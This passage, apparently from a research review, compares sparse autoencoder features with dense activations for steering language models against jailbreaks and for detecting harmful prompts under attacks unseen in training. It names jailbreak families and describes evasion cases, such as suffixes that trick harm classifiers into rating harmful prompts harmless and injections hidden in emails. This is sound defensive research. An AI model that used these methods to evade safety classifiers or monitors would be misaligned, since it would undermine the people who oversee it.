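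*High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that averaging the predictions or weights of several trained networks also beats ordinary training and most specialised methods, though it requires training many models. Averaging does not distinguish causal signals from shortcuts, but it reduces the part of a model that depends on chance. If something similar is true of steering vectors, it favours the regularization explanation.

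*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points over recent methods on three datasets, using a pretrained network with fixed weights. The gain disappeared in the one test that trained the whole network, where the new method scored 95.0% and ordinary training scored 95.1%. That test was easy because the unseen domain was photographs, and the network had been pretrained on photographs. The fixed-network results are more relevant to steering, which also leaves the model's weights unchanged.

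### Invariance training on text shortcuts

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* shows that IRM can work well on text when researchers design the environments for it. The researchers kept a pretrained text encoder fixed and trained only a linear layer on top, either in the ordinary way or with IRM's penalty. In one experiment, they inserted words associated with a label throughout book reviews. The words matched the correct label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test. Ordinary training scored 11.7% and IRM scored 67.2%.

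IRM did 6.9 to 58.1 points better in all nine combinations of three datasets and three ways of creating a shortcut. But it did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data like the training data, where the shortcut would have helped. CC-Delta shows the same trade-off on Gemma 9B, where it did worse than dense steering on familiar attacks.

As the theory predicts, the gains depended on the shortcut's strength differing between the two training environments. Even a small difference helped, and larger ones generally helped more. The study also reviews earlier work on predicting whether one sentence follows from another. In that work, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and helped more when researchers deliberately made a known bias more common in some environments than in others. Jailbreak wrappers are more like the genres, because people wrote them to get answers, not to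 expose a particular shortcut.

Some shortcuts also carry real information. In another experiment, positive film reviews tended to mention Morgan Freeman and negative ones Adam Sandler. With a strong penalty, misleading names lowered accuracy by 4.9 points instead of 18.6, but overall test accuracy dropped from 73.9% to 70.4%. A weaker penalty gave 74.5% overall accuracy but left most of the sensitivity to names. A role-play persona may be a similar case. Attackers often use personas, so a defence that ignores them entirely loses some useful evidence, even though a persona doesn't make a request harmful.

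### Pruning networks

Pruning removes some of a network's weights, so it is the closest equivalent in this field to sparse selection. In one common procedure, researchers train a network, remove the less important weights, reset the others to their starting values and train again. *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts* (2019) found that the resulting smaller networks don't completely overfit to the data used to find them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they generalize better than the full network.

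Modular risk minimization (MRM) found small networks inside shortcut-dependent ones that generalized better than the whole network. But Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *SFP*, object that the search relied on data from outside the training domains. With such data, one can observe which parts fail, which isn't possible when defending against unseen attacks.

*Winning Prize Comes from Losing Tickets* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains why pruning without this help can keep shortcuts. In its simplified model, an invariant feature always matches the label, and a shortcut matches it only with some probability. Pruning starts from a random mask, which marks each weight as kept or removed, and then adjusts the mask according to the errors in predicting labels. Only the shortcuts cause errors, so these adjustments never restore an invariant feature that the random mask left out. The proof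 shows how pruning can fail but not how often it does, because it assumes a linear model, equal weights and perfectly reliable invariant features.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, EVIL, also uses the domain labels. It trains part of the network to predict which domain an image came from. Only weights that matter little for this prediction can return to the main network. The table gives average accuracy on the seven DomainBed datasets. SparseIRM combines pruning with IRM.

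| Weights removed | MRM | SparseIRM | EVIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 62.3 | 63.7 | 64.8 |
| 60% | 64.2 | 64.8 | 66.3 |
| 80% | 60.8 | 61.7 | 63.7 |

Huang and colleagues report 63.8% accuracy for the full network with ordinary training. MRM improved on that by only 0.4 points at its best pruning level and did worse than the full network at the other three. EVIL gained about 2.5 points at best, but it lost its advantage over an ordinary pruning method when they replaced the domain labels with class labels. So which weights were removed mattered more than pruning itself. Oddly, removing 20% of the weights did more damage than removing 60%, and some of these differences may come from details of the training.

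The baseline is also weak. Its seven scores are identical to those Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained for ordinary training with the tuning method under which it did worst. When they tuned on the training domains instead, ordinary training averaged 67.0%, higher than EVIL's best. EVIL falls behind because of the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, it beats the better-tuned baseline by only about 1.2 points.

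SWAD, which averages a full network's weights over the course of training, also did well here. It reached 67.2%, and adding EVIL raised that to 67.7%. Averaging therefore achieved most of sparse selection's gain over ordinary training without removing any weights.

Wang and colleagues have another way to choose what to prune, which doesn't need domain labels. They argue that if most of the training data contain a shortcut, the examples with the smallest errors are probably those where the shortcut works. Their method identifies these examples during training and weakens the parts of the network that respond to them. They report gains of up to 4.72% over other methods based on network structure. The approach depends on the shortcut being common and easy to learn, which seems plausible for role-play wrappers. But the easy examples might also be the ones where the harm is most obvious, in which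 case the method would weaken the parts of the network that respond to harm.

### Certified Circuits

The strongest evidence that careful selection helps comes from *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), whose method keeps only components that are selected reliably. A circuit is the set of parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. The usual way to find one is to score each component on a set of crocodile images and keep the highest-scoring ones, but adding or removing a few images can change the result a lot.

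Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take 50 images of one class and make 1,000 smaller sets, deleting each image with probability 0.6. About 20 images remain in each set.
2. Run the usual selection method on every set.
3. Count how often each component is selected.
4. Keep the component only if there is strong statistical evidence that it would be selected more than 95% of the time.

A component selected in 995 of the 1,000 sets stays, while one selected in 700 does not. With high confidence, the choice of components would then stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements of images, where

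r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here p is the deletion probability and τ is the required share of selections. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change of one image in 50. It doesn't cover a change to a different kind of image. Anani and colleagues tested that case by experiment.

The test switched off everything outside the circuit and measured how often the network still recognised the class. These are the results in percent for ResNet-101, an image network.

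| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, used to find the circuits | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| ImageNet-A, naturally difficult images | 7 | 60 | 94 |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 20 | 73 | 93 |
| ImageNet-C, blurred images | 57 | 72 | 92 |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the network's classes | 81 | 93 | 98 |

The certified circuits kept 27% to 42% of the components, while the ordinary ones kept 40% to 70%. Anani and colleagues found that the components dropped from the "digital watch" circuit mostly responded to things that appear alongside watches, such as hands and wrists.

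However, the accuracy figures are hard to interpret because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. This probably helps explain how part of a network can score 94% on images where the whole network scores 7%. On ImageNet-O, whose objects belong to none of the network's classes, a high score may even be a bad sign.

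The language experiments avoid this problem because the correct answer changes from prompt to prompt. In one task, GPT-2 Small is given a prompt in which Jessica and Rachel went to the garden and Rachel gave a drink to someone, and the correct next word is "Jessica". Certified circuits needed up to 80% fewer connections between components, but they were only slightly more accurate on altered prompts. On the hardest task, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, a difference of six prompts out of 100. Anani and colleagues also chose the certification settings that gave the best results on each test set, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz would count as tuning on the test domain.

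The experiments help to separate the effect of stability from that of sparsity. The figure for the ordinary circuit is its best result across the many sizes that Anani and colleagues tried. Ordinary pruning didn't reach 95% on ImageNet at any of these sizes, so having fewer components can't be the whole explanation. They also tested a majority vote, which uses the same 1,000 sets but keeps every component selected more than half the time. At comparable sizes, it did better than the ordinary circuit but much worse than the certified one. Averaging over many selections therefore explains part of the gain, and the strict threshold explains more.

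The benefit also depends on the network and on how its components are scored. With a simpler score based on activation strength, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from only 20% to 36%. On a vision transformer, whose architecture is closer to a language model's, ordinary and certified circuits scored within about two points of each other on every test.

Stability under random deletions is also a weaker property than invariance. If nearly all cow photographs show grass, a component that responds to grass will be selected from almost every random subset. Likewise, deleting 60% of CC-Delta's 2,020 pairs at random would leave about 808, with roughly 160 from each wrapper, so a feature tied to personas would still be selected nearly every time. Testing whether a feature depends on one kind of wrapper would require removing every pair with that kind of wrapper.

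CC-Delta's score also rewards consistency, so the success of the strict threshold fits CC-Delta's advantage on Llama over selection by mean difference. But we can't tell from this whether the features CC-Delta removed were shortcuts or noise.

### Retraining only the last layer

Sometimes a network has already learned the right features but gives them the wrong weights. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that networks trained in the ordinary way learn features of both the object and the background. The remedy is to freeze every layer of the trained network except the last, then retrain that layer on a small balanced dataset.

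Suppose 90% of cows in the original data stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand. The background alone then gives the right answer 90% of the time. A balanced dataset has equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, so the background gives the right answer only half the time, and using it wouldn't make the new layer more accurate. The new layer learns which features to ignore from the balanced data, so the method doesn't need to make the network sparser.

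*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang et al., 2023) gives a theoretical reason why this works. In the small network it analyses, ordinary training learns invariant features and shortcuts at the same time, but learns the shortcuts faster when they are more strongly correlated with the label than the invariant features are. IRM's penalty adds few new features, so it depends on the features ordinary training has already learned.

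Useful information may also be lost before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) selected features from all layers before retraining and improved accuracy on the groups where the classifier did worst. By analogy, a steering method that acts at a single middle layer, such as CC-Delta, may miss features that are clearer in other layers.

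Steering with SAE features resembles last-layer retraining, since it also leaves the network unchanged and adjusts how much each existing feature is used. The model must already have an internal signal that leads it to refuse, because it refuses most plain harmful requests. CC-Delta's data is not fully balanced, however, because its pairs match in topic but not in whether text precedes the request. Adding plain requests that follow harmless text of similar length would correct this.

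### Attack types as environments

Sparse selection helped most in these experiments when the method also used another signal to identify what to remove, such as domain labels in EVIL or repeated selection in Certified Circuits. For jailbreaks, the attack type could serve as the domain label, and researchers already know which attack produced each prompt, but CC-Delta discards this information by pooling pairs from different attacks.

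The labels aren't enough if the attacks don't differ in the right way. All five wrappers put text before the request, so adding attacks that rewrite the request, such as persuasion, to the fitting data would provide a missing contrast. But these attacks rarely leave matching words for CC-Delta to compare, and comparing whole prompts instead made the defence much worse on Llama.

The size of the effects is another reason for caution. In the DomainBed comparisons, choosing weights more carefully improved accuracy by one to three points. CC-Delta's lead over dense steering against PAIR on Llama was many times larger. The scales differ, but such a large gap would be surprising if the methods differed only in how well they avoid shortcuts. Dense steering did not improve Llama's average result even when familiar attacks were included, so much of CC-Delta's lead on that model may have little to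 do with generalization.

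## Detecting harmful prompts under unseen attacks

Most of the experiments on shortcuts and pruning used images or short texts. Other researchers have tested whether sparse features avoid shortcuts in language model activations. They trained detectors, many of them for harmful prompts, and tried them on attacks or datasets that the detectors hadn't seen. SAE features did worse than raw activations more often than they did better. These results count against the invariance explanation, but they don't refute it, because detection differs enough from steering.

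The detectors are mostly linear probes, which multiply each number in their input by a learned weight, add up the results to get a score, and flag the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. A dense probe takes the raw activation as input, and a sparse probe takes a few SAE features. Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, often shortened to AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

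### A few features against the whole activation

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They had started from nearly the same hypothesis as the invariance explanation, expecting a probe that uses a few good SAE features to pick up fewer spurious correlations than a dense probe and so hold up better on new jailbreaks.

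Smith and colleagues' probes had to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. A harmful prompt kept its label even if a jailbreak made the model comply. The researchers also put harmful-sounding text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, so that the probes couldn't rely on alarming vocabulary alone.

| | Training | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | AIM, a role-play set in a coming-of-age show, a "cocky genius" persona, a GCG suffix | Evil confidant, a prompt by the jailbreak author Pliny |
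| Harmless tasks | Count the words, ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals, find synonyms |
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench, Alpaca | AdvBench, an over-refusal benchmark, internal chat data |
| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the unseen test. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with around 20 features could, and they were almost perfect on new examples of the familiar kinds, but they did worse than the dense probe on the unseen test. The gap was small for probes with five or more features, but Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite result. The gap appeared whether they picked features by mean difference or used a regression that sets most weights to zero. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of it.

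This experiment separates the invariance and regularization explanations better than the steering experiments do. Smith and colleagues point out that a probe can learn three kinds of pattern: noise specific to the training examples, spurious correlations that hold throughout the training distribution, and the true signal. Both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on new examples from the training distribution, so neither had learned much noise. The sparse probes did worse on unseen data, so they must have been worse at capturing the true signal and avoiding spurious correlations.

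The SAE itself causes part of the problem. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, without selecting any features. It scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the raw activation on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on unseen data. With the SAE they had trained further on chat data, the gaps were 0.0024 and 0.039. The information the SAE discarded therefore mattered little for familiar prompts but much more for unfamiliar ones. CC-Delta's steering vector consists only of decoder columns, so it can't use anything the SAE failed to learn.

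Smith and colleagues suggest four reasons for the result and suspect that several are at work:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.
- It may be one, but the SAE may not have learned those concepts cleanly.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the SAE altogether.
- The SAE may represent spurious correlations just as well as the true signal, in which case a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the true signal.

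The last reason is the most damaging to the invariance explanation. For example, in an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because all the questions in the data came from Alpaca, the harmless source, while the harmful prompts were instructions. A rule that selects features by how well they separate the two groups would have kept this one. Smith and colleagues recognised the shortcut when they looked at the feature, then removed it and other formatting differences from the data.

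That cleaning also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts. Together with the easy test, this left the sparse probes little room to improve on it. If the dense probe scores 0.999, a better method can gain at most 0.001, so the experiment could show sparse probes doing worse but not noticeably better. The unseen attacks were also fairly familiar. Evil confidant is a persona prompt much like AIM, and Assogba and colleagues used both to fit CC-Delta.

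Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't really test SAEs. In his view, it tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on "a small set of concepts in a reasonable ontology", and this could be false even if SAEs were perfect. He thinks a fairer test would have people read the features and decide which ones a probe may use. Neel Nanda, a co-author, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a clear gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

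This objection makes the result more relevant to CC-Delta, because the invariance explanation is also a claim about small sets of features. A better reason for caution is that neither selection rule here selects features for behaving consistently, whereas CC-Delta's does. CC-Delta performed much worse when Assogba and colleagues ranked features by mean difference instead.

### Holding out whole datasets

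In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a much harder test with 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts. The prompts include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as emails. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier can label every prompt in these eleven datasets correctly just by identifying which dataset it came from.

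Fomin used the leave-one-domain-out protocol from domain generalization, treating each dataset as a domain. For Llama 3.1 8B, a dense probe had an AUC of 0.996 on new prompts from datasets it was trained on, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. A probe on SAE features did worse on the left-out datasets, with an AUC of 0.838.

The SAE features came from layer 27 and the raw activations from layer 31, but this difference doesn't seem to explain the gap. A dense probe at layer 27 reached an average accuracy of 82.3%, compared with 74.5% for the SAE probe. A more important limitation is that the SAE probe wasn't restricted to a sparse subset of features. It could use all 131,072, with a penalty that shrinks weights but doesn't set them to zero. The result therefore applies to classifying in the SAE's full feature space, and a small subset of the features might have done better or worse.

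Which probe is more accurate also depends on the model. On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe was more accurate than the dense probe (76.2% against 68.3%). On Llama 3.3 70B, it was slightly less accurate at the same layer (81.2% against 83.0%). Even on the small Llama model, the SAE probe did better on 9 of the 17 datasets in the test (Fomin merged two of the 18). Most of its deficit in average accuracy comes from BIPIA, a large collection of prompt injections, on which it scored 26.1% and the dense probe 63.1%. On jailbreaks, the SAE probe was about two points ahead on WildJailbreak and 14 points behind on a multilingual collection.

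To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin defines a retention score. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. The retention score is the smallest ratio between the two:

rⱼ = minimum over datasets i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

In this invented example there are three datasets, and dataset B consists of harmless office emails.

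| Feature | Weight, all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | rⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to ignore the rules | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Email headings | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.15 | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| Question marks | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

The first feature keeps at least 90% of its weight whichever dataset is missing. The second counts as a sign of harmlessness almost entirely because of dataset B, and it would help an attacker who hides instructions in an email. The third feature's weight changes sign depending on which dataset is missing.

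Fomin classifies a feature as a shortcut if its score is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma 3 27B (44%). The exact share means little, because on Llama it would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so someone who checked only how often they fire would have mistaken them for real signs of an attack.

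A feature can have a low retention score without being misleading. Six of the shortcuts on Llama depended on Mosscap, the main collection of password-extraction attempts. A feature that recognises requests for a secret password would lose its weight without Mosscap, even though it detects a real attack. But a shortcut that most of the datasets share would score close to 1. The retention score measures how much a feature relies on particular data, which is only part of what makes it invariant.

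Even so, SAE features carry information about where a prompt came from. When Fomin trained classifiers to identify a prompt's source dataset, accuracy was 96.6% with SAE features and 86.4% with raw activations from the same layer. The SAE classifier had 32 times as many inputs, which may account for some of the difference. But if the SAE's feature space filtered out peculiarities of the source, we would expect accuracy to be lower with SAE features than with raw activations.

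Fomin then tried seven ways to make the probes generalize better. The changes in accuracy on left-out datasets, in percentage points, were small.

| Method | Change |
|---|---|
| Training against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of the size | −0.5 |
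| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | about 0 |
| Deleting the 22 shortcut features (Gemma 3 27B only) | +0.7 |

Removing the directions that identify the dataset hurt detection because the same directions help to identify attacks. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one collection of email attacks but fell by 34.4 points on a collection of attacks through an agent's tools. Removing 16 random directions barely changed accuracy.

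The invariance explanation predicts that deleting attack-specific features improves transfer. Fomin deleted the features that depended most on particular datasets, using labels that CC-Delta doesn't use, and gained less than one point. On Llama, deleting the 14 shortcuts lowered the average AUC by 0.1 points, which Fomin attributes to other features taking over their role. For this reason, Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the loss on new datasets. CC-Delta deletes far more features, keeping only tens or hundreds, and the discarded ones can't make up for each other in a fixed vector. So deletion might matter more in steering than in detection.

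### Features that respond too narrowly

A sparse probe can also fail without relying on any shortcut. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests probes under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the question stays the same, on eight of its 113 classification datasets. The shifts include translating prompts into another language and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. A dense probe on Gemma 2 9B generally handled these shifts better than a sparse one.

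To find out why sparse probes did badly on shifted data, Kantamneni and colleagues examined three tasks where this happened. They had one language model describe the eight features with the largest mean differences and another rank them by relevance to the task. Marks recommends a similar method, but with a human reading the features. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, while the third seemed to need all eight features. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so they concluded that spurious features weren't the main problem.

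In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The top feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French. It detected the English words rather than the idea of a living room, and didn't fire at all on the French translation of the phrase.

A jailbreak that encodes or rephrases a request could defeat a sparse detector. A feature for a dangerous subject may respond to certain words, and payload splitting breaks those words into pieces. A dense probe combines thousands of coordinates, so it may still detect traces of the subject elsewhere in the activation.

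An earlier result from Anthropic was more favourable. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. When they encoded the test prompts or translated them into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, the classifier using SAE features had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one using raw activations. The gap was smaller on the original prompts. These features carried over to new languages, unlike the living-room feature. The team had trained its SAEs on extra biology text, which may have produced better features for this subject, and it asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

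Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the comparison was unfair. To combine information from a whole prompt, the Anthropic team took the highest value across all tokens for each feature and each coordinate of the raw activations. This maximum is meaningful for a feature that is usually zero, but much less so for a raw coordinate, which has no special status. In a test on 60 datasets, SAE probes that took the maximum beat dense probes that read only the last token 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the dense probes also included one that learns which tokens to attend to.

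The Anthropic team also found a shortcut that both of its classifiers had learned. One SAE feature fired on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count and references. The classifier that took SAE features as inputs treated this feature as evidence that a prompt was harmless, as most such prompts in the synthetic training data were. The team wrote three suffixes that activated the feature and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers then rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Inspecting the features helped people find the weakness, but using them as inputs did not prevent it.

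Sometimes the SAE contains a good feature, but the selection rule misses it. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They chose features using 2,000 examples from a reading-comprehension dataset and tested them on other kinds of question, such as equations with undefined variables and questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people. The chosen features transferred well to some of these and badly to others, as did dense probes. One of the two layers they studied had good features for several of the other datasets, but selection on the original data hadn't found them. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original dataset, but on the others it did no better than the best single feature.

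More recent results are mixed too. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) covers attacks on models that process both images and text. Its SAE detector did slightly worse than a dense one when the training and test data were both medical, but the competing methods performed poorly when the subject changed. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) didn't use an SAE. They computed vectors for harmful and harmless personas and trained probes on only the few directions along which these vectors vary most. Across ten datasets, these probes generalized better than probes on the full activations. Restricting a probe to a few well-chosen directions can therefore help, even if they aren't SAE features.

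### Position, length and the source of the text

Detectors on raw activations also learn shortcuts, and some of these shortcuts resemble the position effect in CC-Delta. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a classifier can pass the standard test for injection detectors without running the language model. The classifier used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, and its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98. Standard probes raised false alarms 41% to 80% of the time on conversations without an injection.

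They fixed this by adding matched negatives to the training data: the same conversations without the injection, and harmless text formatted like an injection. Across six models, the false alarm rate fell to between 4% and 27% on conversations without an injection, and from at least 92% to at most 16% on the harmless look-alikes. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. Only the training data had changed, so if position is also a problem for CC-Delta, matched data might solve it more directly than sparsity.

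Probes may also respond to the style or subject of a text collection. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained two probes on Vicuna 7B, an older open model, and measured how well each distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones and one harmless collection from another.

| | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against harmless | 0.933 | 0.643 |
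| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Plain harmful prompts blocked | 89% | 21% |
| Prompts from an attack that adapts to the probe blocked | 0% | 0% |

The early-layer probe was better at distinguishing two harmless collections than at detecting harm. The middle-layer probe detected harm, but it also responded to which collection a prompt came from. With a threshold that Alotaibi and Ahmed set to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions, it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its probes clearly outperformed keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keywords, but they lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

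### Attack types missing from the training data

Dense probes score far below the near-perfect result in the DeepMind experiment when tested on a wider range of attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested internal detectors on twelve families of jailbreak, including persuasion, translation into Zulu and optimized suffixes. They trained a linear probe on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts, none from the twelve families. They then used prompts from real users to set its threshold so that it would flag about 5% or 1% of harmless traffic.

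| Model | Average AUROC | Attacks detected, 5% setting | Attacks detected, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

A probe can have a high AUROC on an attack and still detect almost none of its prompts. For a family of attacks that combines a template with an optimized suffix, the probe on Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.882 but detected only 0.2% of the prompts when the threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The attack prompts scored higher than most harmless prompts, but almost all fell below the threshold. Many comparisons between sparse and dense probes report only the AUROC, so they may miss differences that would matter in use.

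Tehabsim and colleagues also tested how changing a detector's reference data affects detection. The detector compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. They replaced 200 of the harmful prompts with ones in the style of the template-and-suffix attack, then reset the threshold. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts had almost no effect. On Mistral, adding the attack-style prompts reduced detection of the target attack from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Fitting CC-Delta to more kinds of attack might involve similar trade-offs, so a defence fitted to a wider range of attacks isn't certain to do better on every unseen one.

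*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui et al., 2026) describes a detector that tests whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a known attack method. For each known method, it measures how unusual the activations of the last ten prompts would be if they came from that method. If even the best match fits poorly three times in a row, it raises an alarm. This version detected 45.8% of unseen attack methods, and another that uses the whole history of the stream detected 64.8%.

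The detectors could not have raised these alarms if all jailbreaks affected activations in the same way, so activations must carry signals specific to the attack method, as they carry signals specific to the dataset in Fomin's experiment. The invariance explanation depends on such signals, because otherwise selection would have nothing to remove. But the detectors also missed many new attacks. Some of these may have produced activations similar to those of known attacks, as the shared-mechanism explanation would suggest, or the limits on false alarms may have made the detectors too insensitive to pick up the difference.

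### From detection to steering

As with single features, a signal that a probe detects may have no effect on the model's reply. Even if the model uses some of the same information, the probe's direction can work poorly for steering, because training favors whatever separates the two groups most cleanly.

Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ in two signals with independent noise. One signal tracks harm and the other tracks formatting, and only the first affects whether the model refuses. If each signal's noise is normally distributed with the same variance for harmful and harmless prompts, the best linear probe weights each signal by its mean difference divided by its noise variance.

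| | Harm signal | Formatting signal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference between the groups | 4 | 1 |
| Variance within each group | 16 | 0.25 |
| Weight in the best probe | 0.25 | 4 |
| Weight in the mean-difference vector | 4 | 1 |

The formatting signal provides 80% of the difference between the groups' average scores on the probe, so steering along the probe's direction would mostly change that signal and barely affect refusals. The difference between the group means is a worse classifier here but a much better steering vector. One commenter on the DeepMind post informally reported results consistent with this arithmetic. In earlier experiments, probe directions classified well but were no use for steering, while the difference between the group means did well at both.

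Poor detection doesn't rule out good steering. A detector fails when its features don't fire, as happened with the "living room" feature in French, but CC-Delta adds the same vector whether or not its features fire. The first-token features that Lin and colleagues found would be useless for detecting harm, yet steering with them made the model safer. The failures of sparse probes are therefore evidence against the claim that sparse selection finds attack-invariant signals, but they don't show that sparse steering will fail.

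The DeepMind result narrows down what can be wrong with dense steering. On Gemma 2 9B, one linear direction in the raw activations separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly under two unseen jailbreaks. On the same model, Assogba and colleagues found that dense steering did worse than CC-Delta on unseen attacks. The raw activations thus seem to contain a signal of harm that survives at least some new jailbreaks, and finding it doesn't require an SAE. Either the mean difference between plain and wrapped requests is a poor estimate of the useful direction, or those jailbreaks disrupt something other than the model's recognition of harm.

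A probe that predicts whether the model will refuse would be more relevant to this question than one that predicts whether people consider the prompt harmful. The two labels differ whenever a jailbreak succeeds, because the model complies with a prompt that people consider harmful. But even a perfect predictor of refusal might rely on a by-product of the decision rather than its cause.

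## Causal experiments on spurious features and jailbreak mechanisms

Testing whether a model uses some information in its activations requires changing that information and seeing what happens. Some researchers have planted a shortcut in a classifier and then checked whether removing it helps. Others have run such experiments on jailbreaks, where nobody knows in advance which signals matter.

### Deleting a known shortcut

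After the DeepMind result, Sam Marks suggested letting people decide which features a classifier may use. He and other researchers had already tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

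Their method is called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's accuracy depends on each SAE feature, and keep the features with large effects. This left 67.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and the words it makes more likely, then judge whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
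3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

The table shows percent accuracy on the balanced data. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 means it doesn't use gender. The last column shows the lowest occupation accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
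|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons deleted, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features deleted, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

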